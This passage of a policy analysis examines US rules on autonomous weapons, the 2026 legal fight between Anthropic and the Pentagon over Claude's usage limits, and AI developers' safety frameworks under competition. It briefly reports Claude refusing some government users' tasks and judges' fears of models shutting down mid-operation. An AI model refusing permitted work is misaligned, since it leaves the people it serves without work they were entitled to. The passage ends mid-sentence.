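Before development, the reviewers also check that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or require an operator's input if it cannot do so. The design must account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

Four types of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

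- Semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends them to have an autonomous mode.
- Weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must be able to stop them, and they may select only objects, such as incoming missiles.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, under the same two conditions.
- Weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against objects.

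An American version of Nazar Bigun's terminal guidance software would therefore be exempt as semi-autonomous. A drone that searched for infantry would need both approvals, as would a drone like the Bumblebee, if soldiers are right that it can work with or without a pilot. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change substantially.

Any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit waivers to wartime or set a date when they expire. However, the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. The land mine convention, by contrast, does not allow a member at war to leave until the war ends.

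It is hard to tell how much the directive restrains anyone. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which weapons had gone through the review, a spokesperson refused to discuss any particular system. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming". Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no official statement that it had not. The directive might be preventing such deployments, or the weapons might not be ready.

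### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a new strategy for artificial intelligence. The memorandum carries the letterhead of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's other name for the Department of Defense. The strategy set up seven projects to show how fast the department could move. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Another is to develop AI agents that help commanders with tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

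Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define "alignment." In AI research, the word means that a system pursues the goals its makers intend, but officials also use it to mean agreement between offices. If he meant it in the research sense, he was telling the department to override caution about a danger he acknowledged, for the sake of speed.

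The memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, alongside contracting and hiring. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could apparently waive the reviews it requires. But the memorandum does not mention the directive, and it is unclear whether the board would still need the deputy secretary's approval. The under secretary for research and engineering is in charge of setting up the board and also helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development.

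Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, which added to a dispute with companies that set their own limits on use.

Officials who reason as if at war can skip a safety review that would save lives overall. As an invented example, suppose a war will come sooner or later, and a new weapon would save two soldiers a month once the war starts. A review would delay the weapon by six months but has a one in ten chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 50 people, so it saves five lives on average. If the war has already begun, the delay causes 12 deaths, and the army should skip the review. If the war has only a 5% chance of starting now and will otherwise start after the review, the delay causes 0.6 deaths on average, and the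 army should do the review. An official who reasons as if at war will count 12 deaths in both cases and wrongly skip the review in the second.

Supporters of speed can reasonably reply that software keeps changing, so if every version waits six months for review, the army will be six months behind whenever the war starts. It would then suffer the full harm of the delay even though it began the reviews in peacetime. But this is also an argument for quicker reviews. With these numbers, a review that took less than two and a half months would be worth doing even during a war.

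The United States fought in 2026, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the Pentagon's push to use AI in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. Neither country could have defeated or destroyed the United States. Hegseth bases his own argument on a race in military AI, which he expects to continue "for the foreseeable future". Unlike a war, such a race has no clear end after which relaxed rules could be restored.

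### The 90-day order and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order replaced a Biden administration memorandum on AI and national security. Trump complained that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight.

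Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. That fairly describes the order's tone, but the order does not tell the department to weaken the directive. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for rigorous testing. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action when needed. A drone with no radio link after launch seems unlikely to meet that definition. The officials revising the directive could cite the order to support either a looser or a stricter text.

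The department had not published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* urged the department to build human control into the weapons themselves instead of relying on definitions. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 text as the current policy. As far as the public can tell, the written rule has not changed, although Hegseth's memorandum changed how officials are supposed to weigh it.

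### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September. It would be the twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each armed service would also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*.

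The team building the command calls itself Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows beat a larger French army. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued a one-page memorandum on 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives these dates:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
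| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass a law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could probably give the team much of a command's work that way, but not its full legal status.

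The command would not by itself change the rules on autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 directive, a combatant commander may use such a weapon only in the way officials approved, and may not modify it to escape the limits of an exemption. But Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the services are responsible for developing weapons and submitting them for review. The command could then be judged on how fast it delivers weapons while also deciding which ones to submit for review.

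### The case for speed

China is the threat American officials have most in mind. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists it first among "increasingly aligned adversaries", ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea. American officials have said that Xi Jinping told his forces to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. This does not mean he has decided to invade, but a war within a few years is possible. It could be an acute threat to Taiwan's survival, while the more likely risk to the United States would be losing a distant war.

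According to the deterrence argument, China will judge its chances by the weapons it can see, so weapons still under review when a crisis starts will not deter it. A war over Taiwan might also be decided before a new weapon could reach the front. Russia's neighbours similarly argued for having land mines ready before any attack. The deterrence argument is a serious reason to prepare in peacetime, but it doesn't show that the safety review is what makes preparation slow.

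The war in Ukraine provides better evidence about reviews. Wood and Hamilton point out that armies there adapt their software and electronic warfare within days. A target-recognition model improves when engineers retrain it on fresh battlefield data, but testing the new version can take longer than building the next one. Even a small change in the data can alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Testing every version fully may therefore leave soldiers fighting with outdated software, but without those tests an army may not know what its software will do.

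One proposal would place legal and operational advisers inside the companies that want them, so that review happens during development instead of starting when the weapon is finished. The advisers could then find flaws before engineers build further versions on top of them. But advisers who work with a company every day may grow reluctant to disappoint it.

Other causes of delay probably matter more than the directive. The Senate committee blames small stocks of munitions, limited factory capacity, slow procurement and the slow use of battlefield lessons in training. Most of the self-guiding drones that have proved useful in Ukraine would not need the senior review, because a person chooses their targets. Seven months after signing the 2023 directive, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to counter China.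 She evidently thought the Pentagon could move quickly with the review in place, although the plan fell short of its target.

### The case against

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's order. He warned that a hasty update could lead to mistaken attacks on American troops, allies or civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An accident in an allied country might persuade its government to close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore gain by tricking an autonomous weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego asked whether the department had studied that danger, and doubted that 90 days was long enough to do so.

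He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. One was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on these weapons, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. His argument about bases is persuasive because even a government that values foreign lives less than American ones, and cares only about winning, has reason to avoid losing the airfields it would fight from.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a human mistake of this kind. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so he gave permission to fire. The shots hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He concludes that machines should inform such decisions in close ground combat but never make them, because soldiers have to judge intentions and computers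 only match patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

The story supports only part of that conclusion. A human decided to fire and was wrong, and Ramos says software comparing the reports might have caught the contradiction. But his superiors could hold him responsible, and he told his commander at once that the decision was his. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether a commander would be responsible if a swarm hunted down tanks that had left the formation he approved.

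Unclear definitions also affect which weapons get reviewed. According to Just Security, some weapons can work fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of how armies choose to use them. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what people intend, and those running a project can document their own judgment that it qualifies. Software that recommends targets to a person is another problem, and CSIS argues that the directive should treat the AI that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can check them.

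The strongest evidence for caution comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Its report of 14 October 2026 found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan by April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

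These gaps matter to the directive because its reviewers must check that any AI in a weapon is consistent with that plan. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reports that officials admitted to the GAO that AI weapons and other projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office in January 2025, so his memorandum cannot explain all of the neglect. Evidently, a government can let a limit weaken by leaving posts empty, even if it faces no threat and changes no rule.

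### What Congress can do

Congress has passed several laws about Directive 3000.09, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them because they are statutes. They mostly require the department to report to Congress. The department has 30 days to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify Congress when it waives the senior review.

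The duty to report waivers gives officials a reason to avoid ones they would find hard to defend, but it does not let Congress stop a waiver, and the public may never see the notice. If the Barrier Removal Board set aside a review under its own powers, the department might argue that this was not a waiver under the directive and so did not need to be reported.

In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes it as a response to the growing military use of AI. How much the provision would restrain the military depends on what "authority" means. Requiring a person to approve every attack would be stricter than the Pentagon's current directive, while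 requiring only that some commander be responsible would leave current policy largely unchanged.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act on 4 June, the day before Trump's order. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes the charged debates about the war with Iran. A Senate committee later approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its own version of the bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-September the watchdog group POGO considered the bill almost done. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include limits on military AI.

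No final text of the defence bill was public by early December, so it was unclear whether Kelly's amendment would survive. If it becomes law, Congress would have to vote to remove it, whereas the department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own.

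## AI companies' limits on military use, 2018–2026

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can limit how they use it, through a published policy or a contract. Google and OpenAI dropped such limits without a war forcing them to. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits from its terms for the Pentagon, and on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would bar the company from military work. The United States went to war with Iran the next day, while its systems were still running Claude.

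### The limits Google and OpenAI dropped

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used software to find vehicles and people in drone footage because analysts could not watch all of it. Google supplied some of the image recognition. In the spring of 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest, and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications the company would not pursue, including weapons meant mainly to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms.

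Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new policy, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead the technology's development. They also wrote that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law, but they don't rule out any type of weapon.

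Hassabis and Manyika did not argue that AI weapons had become safer. In 2018 Hassabis had signed a public pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. If he still thought them dangerous, the decision resembled a threat overriding caution, except that the pressure came from a long rivalry rather than an acute threat. Google also stood to win military contracts, so it may have had a financial motive besides the one it stated.

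Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The company then dropped the military ban but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. It said it wanted simpler rules and that some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission. This was reasonable, because the old wording would have covered an army payroll office. But OpenAI soon went further, agreeing in December 2024 to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones, and winning a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025.

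Both companies could drop a limit by editing a web page, whereas a country leaving the land mine ban must give six months' notice. Maven had continued despite Google's pledge because the data-analysis company Palantir and other contractors carried on the work.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and sets out the facts that neither side contested. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk at first, and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance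 and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might later be critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

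He objected to mass surveillance because he thought the law had not caught up with AI. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Better models would remove his stated objection to autonomous weapons if they came with proper oversight, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

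Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage equipment. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

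Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That same morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

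The demand predated the war with Iran by several months, so the war did not cause it. The war may have influenced the three-day deadline, but there is no public evidence of that.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the same two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But the terms OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. They prohibit the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said that later changes to the rules would not loosen this limit, and that it would run its models only in the cloud, not on weapons.

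The cloud restriction is a real safeguard, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre. The clause about human control is weaker than Anthropic's limit. Directive 3000.09 does not always require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could approve a fully autonomous weapon without breaching the clause.

In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. By May the Pentagon had also announced agreements with several other companies, including Google, for work on classified networks.

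### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights, because they answer to the public and a software company does not. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

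This argument is strongest where the limits are vague. A contract that bans fully autonomous weapons would give the supplier a say, perhaps during a battle, in unclear cases such as the swarm that hunts scattered tanks. Michael declared in court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

Michael also cited an incident involving Claude and the military operation that captured Venezuela's president on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use. Nobody has shown that Anthropic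 tried to stop it, though an officer planning another raid might reasonably have worried that the company would object.

Anthropic's case rests on what it knows about its own product. The government did not dispute that models like Claude can act against their makers' intentions, or that the risk grows when they work with little supervision. A company that knows its product can fail in this way should say so, whoever decides how the product is used. The Pentagon can answer that it tests each model before use and has its own review of autonomous weapons. But Hegseth had just created a board that could apparently waive that review, so Anthropic had some reason not to rely on the review.

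"Lawful" is also a low standard for these two uses. No treaty or American statute bans autonomous weapons as a category, and much of the surveillance that worried Amodei is legal. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If so, the limits would have had little effect on its work at the time, and the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may set limits at all.

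Neither argument settles whether the Pentagon could punish Anthropic. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The lawsuits were about whether the Pentagon could also call Anthropic a security risk.

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently and send challenges to different courts.

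| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
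| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Lin had already paused the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision a disgrace and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

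Her final ruling in August found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

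Lin also doubted that officials had ever feared sabotage, because they had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. She also struck down the wider bans on Anthropic. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the government said it would appeal.

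The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) read the 2018 law as covering even a supplier with good motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had stopped government users from completing some tasks. The company cannot change an installed model, but it shapes each new version, and the Pentagon will always need new versions. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas called the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations "deeply sobering".

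The best-documented refusals are weak evidence of a military risk. They happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version made for national security agencies, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also stressed that AI models are unpredictable (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). This is equally true of the models that replaced Claude, and it is a reason to keep such models out of autonomous weapons.

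Both rulings can stand because a company might fit the broad definition without fitting the narrow one. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute in her case. Together, the rulings allow contractors to use Claude in their other business but not in work for the Pentagon.

The two courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism motivated the government. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. The courts were reviewing separate designations, so neither ruling overturns the other, but Hegseth made both designations in the same week after the same dispute.

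Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts because it ends a list that includes words such as "sabotage". She said Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her reading fits the purpose of the law better, since any supplier that builds safety limits into its product could otherwise count as a threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

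On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and argued that it should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon excluded it. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

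The war affected the case before either final ruling. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. The judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On Anthropic's side, they counted only the company's money, not any good the limits might do for other people.

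### Claude in the war with Iran

By 2026 Project Maven had grown from software for drone footage into Palantir's Maven system, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and choose targets. The system reportedly used Claude when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported in April that Claude was still in use in the conflict.

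An American strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

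The public therefore does not know whether Maven suggested the school as a target, whether Claude handled any of the information, or how carefully anyone checked it. An old record that marked the building as military could have led to the same strike without any AI.

AI might still have contributed by speeding everything up. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If fifty teams had checked them around the clock, each team would have had about 72 minutes per target. Planners had probably prepared many targets long before the war, which would have given them more time to check the information but also made it more likely to be out of date.

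Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike. The military says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, so Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic had objected to machines that attack without human approval, but it allowed them to help people find targets. If AI did contribute to the deaths in Minab, it did so through a use that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon all accepted.

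### What a contract can do during a war

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were written promises. The company could not enforce them technically or check whether the Pentagon kept them. Similarly, nobody inspected gas stocks under the Geneva Protocol. Restrictions trained into a model are harder to ignore because the model may refuse a task. But the Pentagon most fears a refusal during an operation, and the D.C. Circuit counted such restrictions as part of the risk.

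A supplier's strongest remaining sanction is to withdraw, which is hardest to do during a war. On 5 March, five days after the fighting with Iran began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the switch to other models, for as long as the government allowed it. He did not want to deprive troops of important tools during combat. Trump had also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. Anthropic kept its two limits but never used Claude's importance in the war to make the Pentagon accept them.

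Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than six months. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies' models. The rest was due to move by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One supplier's limit can therefore delay a use and make it more expensive, but only until a rival's product is ready. A supplier has more power when its product has no equal. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

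Competition weakens a limit even if most companies believe in it. Suppose five companies can each supply a suitable model, and each has an 80% chance of refusing a certain use, whatever the others do. The chance that all five refuse is only about 33%. If punishing one company lowers each company's chance of refusing to 50%, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 3%. Companies could make a limit more likely to hold by refusing together, and some of their staff wanted to do so. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic in March, but both companies later supplied the Pentagon's classified networks.

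## AI developers' safety commitments under great-power rivalry

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer may do with a finished model. AI developers have also promised, in published policies called frontier safety frameworks, not to train or release more capable models without certain safeguards. Some of the best-known frameworks have allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors go ahead without them.

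### What the companies promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers and finds that they share a structure. Each company names the abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models for them. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

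OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. The company will not release a model with "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. This makes sense because someone could steal a dangerous model, or OpenAI could lose control of it, before release.

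Most of the developers' safety policies followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments contain no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, but they are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them.

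Each company also sets its own thresholds, and METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on how much risk is acceptable. One of the sixteen signatories, Zhipu, is Chinese, but METR's comparison of twelve developers includes no Chinese companies.

### Clauses about competitors

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some safeguards do society much less good if only one company applies them. For example, if one company stores a dangerous model securely, a thief can still steal one from whichever company has the weakest security. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework twice. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety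 Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, credits that version with a higher security standard but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

OpenAI added a more specific clause in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions: the company must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of both the clause and OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

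Britain and France reserved a similar right under the Geneva Protocol, to use gas if an enemy used it first. OpenAI's clause is stricter because it does not let the company lower its safeguards to its competitor's level. But a gas attack is hard to mistake, whereas OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, often without being able to see them.

The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it sounds. If five companies each add a 1% chance of catastrophe, they create a combined risk of almost 5%, yet each can call its own share too small to matter.

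Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections each one required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic ended that promise in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, and adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for external review.

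Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The revised policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in its July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

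The revision took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. No public evidence connects the two events, and Anthropic must have been drafting such a long document for some time.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review by Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Anthropic's defence has some merit, because a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause is also little use if it lapses once pausing would hurt the company.

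All three companies still describe advanced AI as dangerous, so these changes seem to override their caution rather than reflect a change of mind. But the pressure on them was mostly commercial, and none of the clauses requires the competitor to be foreign. Amodei makes the great-power argument more clearly in his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026).

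### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the logic of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model has five assumptions:

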